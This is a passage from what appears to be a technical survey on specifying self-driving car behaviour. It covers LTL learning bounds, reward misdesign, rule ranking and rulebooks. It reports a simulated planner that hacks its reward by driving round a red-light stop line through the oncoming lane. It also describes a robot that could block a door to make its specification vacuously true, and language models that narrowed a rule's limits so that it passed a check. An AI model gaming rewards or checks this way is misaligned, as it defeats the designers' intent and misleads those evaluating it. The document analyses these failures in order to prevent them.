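### Knowing how rare the rarest event is

The two-building argument fails if the learner knows that no possible event has a probability below some p. The learner can then sample each action often enough to be nearly certain of having seen everything that can happen. If p is 0.001, for example, 5,000 samples miss a given outcome less than 1 per cent of the time.

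Wagner and colleagues worked out almost exactly how much data this takes for missions that must visit certain states infinitely often. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a learner needs

1/p + B/ε²

samples for each state and action, where B limits the expected time before the robot settles into its long-run routine. Their algorithm begins by finding the sets of states in which the robot can remain forever. For this it needs to know only which transitions are possible, which accounts for the 1/p. It then treats each set as a single state and solves an average-reward problem, which accounts for the rest.

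If p is one in a million, B is 100 steps and ε is 0.01, both terms equal a million. An earlier 2022 bound had S²B/ε⁴ in place of the second term, where S is the number of states, which comes to 10¹⁶ for 1,000 states. Wagner and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the 1/p term. Reaching a goal and staying there takes only about B/ε² samples, but for an endless patrol the learner must also rule out a rare way of leaving the routine for good.

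The method also handles a second requirement. For example, it can maximise the probability of servicing a set of locations while guaranteeing a certain probability of returning to the charger again and again. The planner may then need one extra bit of memory to record which of the two goals it visited last.

This is the strongest result for learners that have to stop after a finite time, but the engineer has to supply p. That means vouching that every relevant event that can happen does so at least once in a million steps on average, which is hard to establish by testing. The learner must also be able to try any action from any state any number of times. This is possible in a simulator but not on a street, so the guarantee covers only the simulator.

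### Learning that is right in the end

If the engineer can't supply p, the learner can keep guessing smaller values. Palasamudram and colleagues do this in stages when the task is to reach a goal. In stage k, their algorithm assumes the smallest probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and aims for an error and a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ each.

Suppose plans A and B are the only choices and the smallest probability in the environment is 0.001, plan B's risk of failure. The assumption becomes true at stage 10, since 1/2¹⁰ is just under 0.001. By then the permitted error is far smaller than the gap of 0.049 between the plans, so any policy that meets the target must be plan B. The probability that stage 10 or any later stage goes wrong is at most 1/512, or about 0.2 per cent. Palasamudram and colleagues prove that in every environment the algorithm will, with probability 1, reach a stage after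 which it returns only optimal policies. On standard benchmarks, it found optimal policies quickly.

Le and colleagues had used average rewards to reach the limit where the discount factor approaches 1. Their algorithm solves a series of discounted problems, using a factor of 1 − 1/k in round k and solving each one more accurately than the last. For plans A and B, the factor passes 0.9983 at about round 600. Since their reward machines cover all of LTL, this settled an open question about whether a learner can find optimal policies for LTL at all.

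Neither algorithm can detect when it has finished. The stage at which Palasamudram and colleagues' method becomes reliable depends on probabilities that the learner doesn't know, and they use that stage only in the proof. An engineer who stops after stage 9 or stage 20 can't tell from the theorem whether the resulting policy is optimal.

Kazemi and colleagues aim for robots that learn continuously, without anyone returning them to a starting position. Their average-reward method converges to optimal policies for missions that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, such as GF(roomA) ∧ GF(roomB). A designer can add a secondary goal, such as saving energy, which the planner pursues only among the policies that satisfy the mission best. In their tests, the method found optimal policies in continuing tasks where earlier approaches failed.

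The method assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it eventually leaves and never returns to. A robot that can break down beyond repair doesn't fit this assumption. The method also excludes prohibitions, because a single bad step violates them. Kazemi and colleagues point out that a designer can put "eventually" in front of any formula to bring it into the permitted class. This doesn't change the meaning of a patrol requirement, but it turns the school-bus rule into FG(signals_on → ¬pass), which a car satisfies even if it passes a hundred stopped buses, as long as it eventually stops doing so for good.

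## Which is easier to get wrong, a reward or a specification

A misplaced "eventually" can make the school-bus rule almost worthless, and a reward can contain errors that are just as hard to see, such as weights that penalise a crash less than a delay. Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately, examining the rewards in published driving systems and testing how well people read and write specification formulas.

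### Eight checks on a driving reward

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving planners. They studied ten in detail, usually writing to the researchers for missing information. The systems are old now, but the eight checks Knox and colleagues developed apply to any reward. A reward that fails any of the first four checks in the table is flawed, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

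| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The car earns points for staying in the middle of its lane |
| Wrong order of preference | A trip that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked |
| Wrong tolerance of risk | Driving scores higher than parking even if the car crashes every few kilometres |
| Loopholes | The car drives in circles to collect points for progress |
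| Missing attributes | Nothing in the reward depends on passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count the same damage |
| Trial-and-error design | Engineers adjust the weights until one algorithm drives well |
| Incomplete description | A paper omits the discount factor or the length of a time step |

Reward shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that usually helps, to speed up learning. It becomes unsafe when the additions change which policy is best. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. One safe method gives the car points as it gets closer to its goal and takes the same number away as it moves back, so driving in a circle earns nothing.

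Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. They studied eight of those 13 in detail, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or offered any guarantee that it was harmless. Eight research teams described how they designed their rewards, and all eight used trial and error. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and test roads that the team used.

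### How large a crash penalty has to be

To check how the ten rewards rank outcomes, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the rewards contained enough information for the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

They then worked out how many crashes each reward would tolerate. Let p be the probability of completing a trip safely, and suppose that every other trip ends in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

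G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return. At that point there are p/(1 − p) completed trips for every crash, and the crashed trip adds half a trip more, so the distance per crash is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

In an invented example, a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10 km trip, loses P points if it crashes and earns nothing if it stays parked. A completed trip earns 100 points, and one that ends in a crash halfway earns 50 − P. Driving and staying parked therefore have the same expected score when the car averages one crash every P/10 kilometres.

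| Crash penalty P | Return for crashing halfway | Driving beats parking if the car crashes less than once every |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | Always better, even with a certain crash |
| 200 | −150 | 20 km |
| 10,000 | −9,950 | 1,000 km |
| 8,290,000 | −8,289,950 | 829,000 km |

The last row matches the US average for police-reported crashes. A designer who sets the penalty at 10,000 points would be accepting one crash every 1,000 km, even though the penalty may seem severe because it equals the reward for a hundred completed trips.

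Under even the most cautious of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States would score higher by driving than by parking. Little of that gap can be explained by the figure for drunk teenagers being a rough estimate, or by one of the nine rewards coming from a racing video game, where road standards do not apply.

A poor score on this test doesn't mean that the trained car will crash, because it earns more by completing the trip safely when it can. The crash penalty matters most when the car should stay parked because any driving is dangerous, for example on an icy road. CaRL's 2025 reward, in the form described earlier, has the same weakness. A crash halfway along the route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns none.

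Designers also have a practical reason to keep the penalty low. Early in training a planner crashes often, and with a high penalty it may learn never to move, as Bouton and colleagues' car did. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a planner that already drives reasonably well, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the planner improves.

### Running a red light in the oncoming lane

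Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, show what such errors look like in simulation. They trained planners by self-play on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them in real traffic. They took most of their reward from Gigaflow, tested the planners in the CARLA simulator and watched recordings of the failures.

In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations inspected, the planner exploited a gap in the reward. The reward subtracted points for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but each stop line covered only the lane leading into the junction. The car steered into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and crossed the junction without a penalty. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the planner earns a high return in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward.

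The other 84 per cent arose because training and CARLA defined running a red light differently. In training, a car broke the rule only if it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has already crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red. Gigaflow's planner had a very similar penalty but committed almost no red-light violations on the same benchmarks, and Sisask and colleagues do not know why. This gap in the reward can therefore lead to violations, but does not always do so.

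The researchers deliberately left out a penalty for ignoring stop signs, because their map used the same kind of line for stop signs and yield signs. Yield signs are much more common in Tartu, and a car should stop at one only to let someone pass. The researchers observed 117 stop-sign violations.

| What happened | Share of the 117 violations |
|---|---|
| No other vehicle was there, or the car had no need to interact with one | 62% |
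| The car stopped to yield, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| The car did not stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

Most of these violations follow directly from the designers' decision. The last group, about 16 cases, would also be failures at a yield sign.

Sisask and colleagues tested the planner in 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The cars had learned to avoid each other but not who should go first. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the encounters, although it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the planner, its behaviour changed in only one encounter, so it had apparently not learned what the lines meant.

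Writing the red-light rule in logic would not have closed the loophole by itself. Suppose the label *cross_line* is true only when the car touches the line across its own lane. The formula

G(red → ¬cross_line)

then permits the detour through the oncoming lane, and a synthesis algorithm could choose it if no other rule forbids driving there. The mistake lies in the label, which a reward and a formula can share. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction on red. In logic, the equivalent change is to use a label for entering the junction. They have not yet found a general way to determine whether a car has yielded at a stop line, and an engineer who wanted to write that rule as a formula would need the same definition.

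### Three mistakes in a short formula

Other mistakes are specific to logic. The school-bus rule, G(signals_on → ¬pass), holds on every trace in which *signals_on* is never true. If a programming error keeps that label false, a car can pass every bus and still satisfy the rule, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. A model checker will report that the specification holds, and engineers may take this as proof that the car stops for buses.

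Another mistake comes from the word "until". An engineer might translate "do not pass until the signals are off" as

¬pass U ¬signals_on

Because "until" requires the awaited event to happen, a car violates this formula if it waits forever behind a broken-down bus whose lights keep flashing. A synthesis algorithm that allows for such a breakdown would report that no planner can guarantee the rule, although waiting is safe. The formula can also be too weak, because if the signals are off at the start of the trip, it is satisfied immediately and places no restriction on the rest.

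The engineer can correct both problems with "weak until", written W, which allows the wait to last forever, and with an "always" at the front:

G(signals_on → (¬pass W ¬signals_on))

This means exactly the same as the original school-bus rule, which is shorter and uses no "until" at all.

A less obvious problem is that a robot can satisfy a specification by making one of its assumptions false. The patrol robot with the specification GF(door_open) → (GF(roomA) ∧ GF(roomB)) has to patrol only if people keep opening the door, but it can park against the door so that nobody can open it. The formula is then true because its assumption is false, and the robot has met its specification without patrolling. The same could happen with a car whose task assumes that a school bus will eventually turn its signals off. If the car stops where it blocks the children from crossing, the driver may have to leave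 the signals on, and the car no longer has to reach its destination.

This resembles reward hacking. A planner computed from a formula looks for any behaviour that makes the formula true, just as a trained planner looks for any behaviour with a high return.

### How well people read formulas

Two studies suggest that checking whether a specification matches what people want is harder than it seems, though supporters of formal methods often argue that people can do this by reading it.

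Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the work behind *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a speaker at a robot planning talk made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody else in the audience pointed it out. They tested students taking a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers | Students, 2022 |
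|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

People made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them, and writing is the task that matters most for a new specification. The most common mistake was leaving out an "always". Leaving it out of the school-bus rule would give signals_on → ¬pass, which applies only to the first moment of the trip. When reading formulas, about half the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 also wrongly thought that "until" allows the awaited event never to happen.

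Some participants wrote formulas of the form G(red) U ¬red for a light that stays red and then goes off. But G(red) means the light is red forever, so a light that starts red can never satisfy the formula.

These error rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary work. Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had caused the most confusion in an earlier round and asked the students not to use software that could check the meaning of their formulas. Even so, more than a quarter of the researchers' attempts were wrong, which is a good reason not to rely on one person's reading.

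*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) gave 62 people a more demanding task. Each participant saw 30 STL specifications for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each one, they had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, whether some such plans could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. On average they were right 45 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The first answer was correct for half of the specifications, so someone who always chose it would have scored about 50 per cent.

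Participants usually accepted a specification whether or not it was valid, so they missed most of those that allowed the team to lose, which are the ones a safety reviewer most needs to catch. The 13 people who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the symbols into English did not measurably improve accuracy, although participants preferred it.

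Siu and colleagues warn against applying their figures directly to real engineering, because the participants were new to the task and had little training. Their results are still strong evidence against the claim that people can judge a formula just by reading it. They do not show that rewards are easier to judge, because nobody in either study had to predict how a car would drive from a list of reward weights. Knox and colleagues' review suggests that specialists would find that hard too.

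### Rules drafted by language models

Traffic law is long and varies between countries, so several teams have tried using language models to write driving rules. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to work out which of 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law apply in which situations. Without further training, the model found 96 per cent of the situations that applied, but only 19 per cent of its matches were correct. For example, it often matched provisions that mentioned traffic lights to junctions or crosswalks as well.

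The researchers then organised the situations into a hierarchy of 227 categories and trained a short prompt for each one. The share of correct matches rose to 76 per cent, and the model still found 95 per cent of those that applied. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between its list of required behaviours and an expert's wording rose from 0.23 to 0.73, and the match for prohibited behaviours rose from 0.15 to 0.77. Despite these gains, the rules still contain too many errors for anyone to use them unchecked. They are also written in ordinary text, so someone still has to translate them into formulas, the step that Greenman and colleagues' participants found hardest.

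Such rules can already be useful with expert checking. Jian and colleagues built a monitor from their rules and used it on 20 automated vehicles in a Chinese competition. It flagged 85 per cent of the vehicles for crossing lane markings illegally, and experts confirmed its results.

Language models can also repair a rule that no longer matches a car's behaviour. In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) started with a rule for predicting when a simulated car would stay in its lane, which was wrong in 27 of 198 runs. They asked eight versions of language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to revise it, and all eight produced a rule with no mismatches.

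This perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers scored the new rules on the same 198 runs they had used to correct them. Some models had added limits that the car's stated operating conditions did not justify, such as changing "greater than 0" to "between 0 and 8". A rule makes no prediction outside its limits, so narrowing them can remove a mismatch without making the rule more accurate. Other models introduced new variables or returned the rule in a format that the software could not use. The models that made the broadest changes tended to give the most detailed explanations, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a change is right. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a test on the same runs would not show whether they do.

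Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, automatically check the specifications that a language model writes. The model writes STL descriptions of dangerous situations for testing planners, such as another car braking suddenly, rather than rules for the planner itself. The checker rejects a description if its attack condition already holds when the scenario begins, if the tested car would react before it could have noticed the danger, or if a speed or acceleration is physically impossible. The model gets up to three chances to correct the errors, and the software never runs a description that still fails. The method produced at least one valid test for 11 of 16 types of situation that lead to crashes.

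### Finding mistakes before anyone drives

Supporters of specifications can answer the reading studies by saying that engineers don't have to rely on reading. A formula has an exact meaning, so software can look for many of these mistakes before anyone builds a planner. To check whether the school-bus rule holds vacuously, an engineer can use a model checker to try to prove G(¬signals_on), which means that the signals are never on. The proof should fail and produce an example of a bus with its signals on. If it succeeds, the rule never applies in the model. For the patrol robot, the engineer can check that people can still open the door from every state the robot can reach.

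Someone writing a formula can also use software to check whether it allows something unintended. *STL Debugger*, described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), produces example behaviours that satisfy the formula. Its developers know logic well, but still found it useful for correcting their own formulas. For the formula ¬pass U ¬signals_on, such a tool could show a trip on which the signals are off at first and the car later passes a bus with its signals on.

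Engineers can also test a reward by writing pairs of trips in which one is clearly better and checking that the better trip earns the higher return. Knox and colleagues' comparison of a parked car with a crash is one such test, and it takes only a few minutes once the reward is written down. But this method covers only the cases that someone thinks of. If a car loses 1 point for each second of delay and 100 points for passing a stopped bus, the reward correctly ranks waiting above passing when the bus stops for 40 seconds, but wrongly ranks passing above waiting when it stops for three minutes.

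*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) proposes using a model checker before training to examine the reward function and to find out whether any acceptable plan exists with the car's sensors and available actions.

Another option is to learn the reward from people. They compare pairs of trips, and an algorithm looks for a reward that explains their choices. A common model assumes that people prefer trip A to trip B with probability

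1 / (1 + e^(G(B) − G(A)))

If A's return is 2 points higher, people should choose it about 88 per cent of the time. This spares designers from choosing the weights themselves, and people may notice differences between trips that they would not have thought to write down.

However, the method has trouble with crashes. Almost everyone prefers a parked car to a crashed one, but in the 10 km example that preference fits a penalty of 200 points as well as it fits one of 8.29 million. To tell these penalties apart, researchers have to ask how much risk of a crash people would accept to complete a trip, and most people can't reliably answer that for risks of one in 80,000.

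Specifications have an advantage for requirements with a clear boundary. Software can often determine whether a formula allows a car to pass a stopped bus, even when people misread the formula. Whether a 100-point penalty is enough to prevent passing depends on every other term in the reward and on how long the bus stays. The advantage is smaller for comfort or the space to leave beside a cyclist, because a formula also requires an engineer to pick a number, and a model checker can't verify that the number is right.

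## When rules conflict

Formulas that each express exactly what their writers meant can still contradict one another on the road. Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a car's lane beside a solid centre line. If the van never moves, no planner can satisfy

G(¬cross_line) ∧ F(destination)

A synthesis algorithm will correctly report this conflict, which helps at the design stage but not when a car is already behind the van. The same problem arises when a pedestrian steps out and the car can avoid her only by braking harder than a comfort rule allows. A planner that maximises a reward can always choose an action, since at least one available action has the highest expected return.

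Engineers can resolve a conflict between rules by writing an exception, such as permission to cross the line when a stationary vehicle blocks the lane. But 200 rules form 19,900 pairs, and some conflicts involve three or more rules. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) write in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that listing every conflict is often intractable. They add that conflicts also arise because other road users break the rules or because the planner's assumptions turn out to be wrong, and no list of exceptions can anticipate every such case.

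### Breaking the rules as little as possible

Researchers in formal methods responded with minimum-violation planning. A plan gets a violation score for each rule, which is zero if the plan keeps the rule and grows the more the plan breaks it. In an example from *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car that is 1 metre over the lane divider at its furthest point scores 1 metre against the rule "stay in lane for all times". The planner looks for the plan with the least violation, so it always has an answer. If a plan keeps every rule, all its scores are zero and no other plan can beat it. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe the aim as making any violation formally justifiable.

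Two early methods differ in which requirements they allow a planner to break. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) looks for a path that satisfies the most important parts of a specification when no path satisfies all of it. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) requires the path to reach the destination. It finds the paths that do so while breaking the safety rules least, then chooses the one that minimises the cost function. A car with this planner would get past the van, but it would also pass a school bus that had broken down with its signals on if there were no other way to reach the destination.

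Both methods need a way to compare violations of different rules, such as crossing a line by a metre and arriving a minute late. Engineers can either give each rule a weight and add up the weighted violations, or rank the rules.

### Thirty seconds behind a school bus

Suppose a car is waiting behind a school bus that has its signals on, and an ambulance is stuck behind the car. If the car waits, it breaks the rule "do not impede priority vehicles" for 30 seconds. If it passes, it commits a single violation of the rule against passing a stopped school bus. Cars running the software that Waymo recalled in December 2025 sometimes passed in a similar conflict.

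| Plan | Bus rule broken | Seconds of impeding | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 30w₁ |
| Pass | 1 | 0 | w₂ |

The weighted-sum planner passes if 30w₁ exceeds w₂. If w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 50, the car waits for 30 seconds but would pass if it expected to wait 51 seconds.

A lexicographic order compares plans the way a dictionary orders words. The planner lists each plan's violations with the most important rule first, then chooses the plan with the smaller number at the first entry where they differ. With the bus rule on top, waiting is (0, 30) and passing is (1, 0), so the car waits, and it would still wait if the delay were three hours. The lower rule matters only between plans that tie on the bus rule. If the car can stay behind the bus and pull over to let the ambulance by after ten seconds, it will.

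A mistake in the ranking can be worse than a mistake in a weight. If the two rules were in the opposite order, the car would pass every stopped bus to avoid holding up a priority vehicle for even one second. But a reviewer can spot that mistake by reading the two rules, whereas a weight of 50 doesn't look obviously wrong.

A large enough weight can sometimes have the same effect as a ranking. If no bus ever stops for more than ten minutes, any w₂ above 600w₁ makes the car wait every time. No fixed weight works when the violation of the higher rule can take any value in a range, because two plans may then differ on it by an arbitrarily small amount. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1954 result by the economist Gérard Debreu that no single numerical score can represent the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers. Such a score would need a separate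 interval for each possible value of the higher rule's violation. There are uncountably many values, but the number line has room for only countably many intervals that don't overlap, since each must contain a different fraction.

The usual solution is the preemptive method, in which the planner minimises violations of the top rule, then minimises violations of the second without increasing violations of the first, and so on down the list. Penlington and colleagues criticise this method as short-sighted, because the search at each level ignores the rules below and can settle on a poor solution that later levels cannot undo. They instead use a weighted sum in which the weights of lower-ranked rules shrink as the search goes on, so every rule influences the early steps and the higher-ranked rules dominate towards the end. They prove that the search approaches a point where small changes no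 longer reduce violations of the top rule, though a quite different plan might still be better.

Both methods ran in a simulator with recorded traffic. In one scene, another vehicle cuts in and joins a traffic jam ahead, and the car can either stay behind it or change lane. Changing lane was better because arriving on time ranked above keeping to the lane. The preemptive planner stayed behind in all 15 variants of this scene. The new planner changed lane in 14 and had the better result in 13, if differences below 0.001 on any rule count as ties. However, its average violation of the top rule, which covers collisions and clearance, was larger than the preemptive planner's (0.0038 against 0.00006). In ordinary driving, the two tied in 117 of 150 scenes. The new method looks better at finding a way out of a traffic jam, but these figures don't show that it is safer.

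### Rulebooks

A complete ranking requires a decision about every pair of rules, including pairs that nobody has strong views on. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a method that lets designers leave some of these decisions open. They developed it at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the parts maker Aptiv.

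A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a pre-order, so one rule may rank above another, rank equally with it, or be unranked relative to it. Each rule gives every outcome a violation score of zero or more. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less. If the designer ranks every rule strictly above or below every other, outcomes are ordered lexicographically.

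Censi and colleagues illustrate the definition with four paths for a car that comes up to an obstacle.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The rule against being blocked ranks highest and path length ranks lowest. The rules on lane keeping and clearance are in between, unranked relative to each other. Path a is worse than all the others because it is blocked. Path c is better than d because it is shorter and the two are otherwise equal. Paths b and c tie on the top rule but are not comparable, since b is worse on clearance and c is worse on lane keeping. The developer may choose either by ranking these two rules. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, c is best,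 and if the order is reversed, b is best. The planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, produced the corresponding path for each ranking.

Rulebooks can also be extended without reversing earlier decisions. Censi and colleagues prove that a designer can add a priority between two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule at the bottom without losing any strict preference between outcomes. Regulators could therefore agree on an international rulebook and let each country refine it in these ways. Adding a rule in the middle, however, can reverse choices that lower-ranked rules used to decide.

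### Why the car may never set off

A strict order works well for the bus rule, but it can keep the car from ever setting off when the top rule is about risk. Most designers would rank avoiding collisions first. If the violation score is the probability of a collision, a parked car scores zero and every trip scores slightly more, so the car stays parked however long the delay. Here are some invented figures for one trip.

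| Plan | Collision risk | Journey time |
|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | Never arrives |
| Drive slowly | 1 in 10 million | 25 min |
| Drive normally | 2 in 10 million | 15 min |
| Hurry | 4.9 in 10 million | 14 min 50 s |

Halder and colleagues give a similar example, in which a plan that violates the higher rule by 3.005 and the lower rule by 100 beats one that violates them by 3.006 and 2. The difference of 0.001 on the higher rule decides the comparison, so the difference of 98 on the lower rule has no effect.

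One repair is to treat small differences in the highest-priority score, risk, as ties. Suppose the tolerance is 1.5 in 10 million. Driving slowly then ties with staying parked on risk and wins on time, and driving normally beats driving slowly in the same way. But driving normally is riskier than staying parked by 2 in 10 million, more than the tolerance, so staying parked wins. Each of the three plans loses to one of the others, so the planner has no best choice.

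The designer can avoid this circle by changing the violation score to count only risk above a limit of, say, 5 in 10 million. All four plans then score zero on the top rule, so journey time decides among them. Unfortunately, the car then picks the fastest plan, which more than doubles its risk to save ten seconds.

The designer can fix this by putting the remaining risk and the journey time in a class of equal rank below the limit. Censi and colleagues allow rules in such a class to be merged into one weighted sum. If a risk of one in a billion counts as much as one second, driving normally scores 200 + 900 = 1,100, hurrying scores 490 + 890 = 1,380, and driving slowly scores 100 + 1,500 = 1,600. The car drives normally because that option has the lowest score.

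This brings back the weights that the ranking was supposed to replace, and the designer must again decide how much delay is as bad as a collision, here about 32 years. But this trade-off applies only to risks below the limit. If the bus rule ranks above this class, no amount of time saved can justify passing a stopped bus. I think this mixture is more sensible than a pure ranking or a pure sum, because it uses weights only where people accept trade-offs and a ranking everywhere else.

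### Twelve ranked rules in simulated traffic

Halder and colleagues write the rules in signal temporal logic (STL), count negative robustness as a violation, and sort the violations of each rule into a fixed number of levels. Speeding violations of 0.5 and 1 km/h can share a level, while one of 10 km/h belongs in a higher level. Because every plan has exactly one level for each rule, the ranking of plans cannot contain a cycle. However, two nearly identical plans may get different levels, and a plan that is slightly worse on a higher-priority rule may still rank above another if both have the same level for that rule.

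With a limited number of levels, a weighted sum can represent the ranking exactly. Their example is a car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Collisions have one level of violation, lost progress has six and leaving the lane has three, in that order of importance. The sum is

32 × collision + 4 × lost progress + leaving the lane

| Path | Collision | Lost progress | Leaving the lane | Sum |
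|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass, partly return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass, get furthest, don't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Keep to the lane, make little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

A collision adds 32 to a path's total, while the two lower-ranked rules together can add at most 27, so a path with a collision always has a higher total than one without. The planner can then use an ordinary solver to find the path with the lowest total.

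A reward built from these weights can break the ranking when outcomes are uncertain, because it averages over them. Suppose a path has a 98 per cent chance of passing cleanly and a 2 per cent chance of hitting the vehicle. Its average sum is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 48 = 5.86, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 6 for a path that never collides but only partly returns to the lane. A reward maximiser would accept a 2 per cent risk of a crash to stay slightly closer to its lane. Halder and colleagues' planner avoids this problem because it assumes that each plan has one certain outcome, with other road users continuing at constant velocity.

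To find a three-second plan, the solver tries up to 1,000 random variations of the steering and acceleration, gives more weight to those with low sums, and repeats this 20 times with smaller and smaller variations. The researchers ranked 12 rules, with respecting the vehicle's physical limits and avoiding collisions at the top, followed by making way for ambulances. Staying in lane, giving way at intersections and obeying the speed limit came lower, and keeping to a schedule came last.

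In a simulated left turn, the car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in. The researchers' violation score combined how far the car was out of its lane with how long it stayed there. With a score that measured only time, the car instead drove off the road to let the ambulance pass and did not come back.

They also compared their planner with the preemptive method on 1,750 scenarios from the CommonRoad benchmark.

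| | Single sum | Preemptive method |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a plan | 0.38 s | 4.9 s |
| Scenarios with no plan found | Not reported | 51.3% |

Where the preemptive method found a plan, the two methods did almost equally well. It may have failed so often partly because the implementation discarded every random variation that did worse on an earlier rule. The researchers' solver did at least as well as each of five other solvers in 74 to 93 per cent of scenarios.

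The speed-up is large, but the planner is still too slow for the schedule in the left-turn test, where the car made a new plan after every 0.2 seconds of driving. The researchers have not tested it on a real vehicle or compared it with a planner that uses weighted costs. They object to weights because suitable values vary between situations and take a lot of tuning, but their results don't show that a ranked planner drives better than a well-tuned weighted one. Their method also needs some tuning, since engineers must set the range of violations for most of the rules.

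Halder and colleagues would use this planner only after an ordinary planner, and possibly a program that repairs its plans, had failed to keep every rule. A safety operator or an automated check would then have to approve the violation, or the car would carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre. A human approver can also make mistakes, like the remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a bus had no active signals.

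### Who should decide the order

An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows how much the ranking of rules matters. They gave their planner false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision.

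When all collisions had the same rank, the car swerved into the opposite lane, which gave it more distance to slow down and a lower speed at impact. When collisions that would be the car's fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side. Under the second ranking, the car avoids blame but collides at a higher speed. A manufacturer that pays for the collisions its cars cause may prefer this ranking, while passengers would probably prefer the slower impact.

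Censi and colleagues conclude that engineers should not make such choices. They want national and global regulations to set the priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate, and would leave the rest to manufacturers. nuTonomy's own system used about 15 rules at the time, but they estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups. They put human safety first and regarded the order of the other groups as open to discussion.

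Traffic law settles some conflicts, mostly through exceptions to particular rules. British drivers may cross a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. Jian and colleagues note that a driver's duties depend on the situation and the jurisdiction, and that a single left turn may involve provisions on signals, road markings and right of way. They sort the requirements they derive from Chinese law into things a car must do and things it must not do. These categories don't rank the requirements, so someone still has to decide which of two should give way when a car cannot meet both.

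Researchers have also asked the public to judge how cars drive, which can show where a ranking of rules departs from what people consider reasonable. One study that Mehdipour and colleagues describe compared a rulebook with models learned from data, using judgements from people recruited online of how cars drove in 92 traffic scenarios. Such judgements are less useful for rare collisions, which few people have experienced. Majority approval can also be a poor guide, since most drivers might well approve of passing a stopped bus when they are late. Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus on how far self-driving cars should follow prioritised rules.

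A regulator that has ranked the rules can use the ranking to judge a car's behaviour after the event. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a test that a car fails if it could have taken another path that broke only lower-ranked rules. A car that crossed a solid line to get round a van would pass if every alternative broke a rule at least as important. A car that passed a stopped school bus to make way for a priority vehicle would fail if it could have waited and broken only the lower-ranked rule against impeding such vehicles. The regulator would not need to know whether the planner used formulas, weights or a neural network.

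## Whether a guarantee about a model holds on the road

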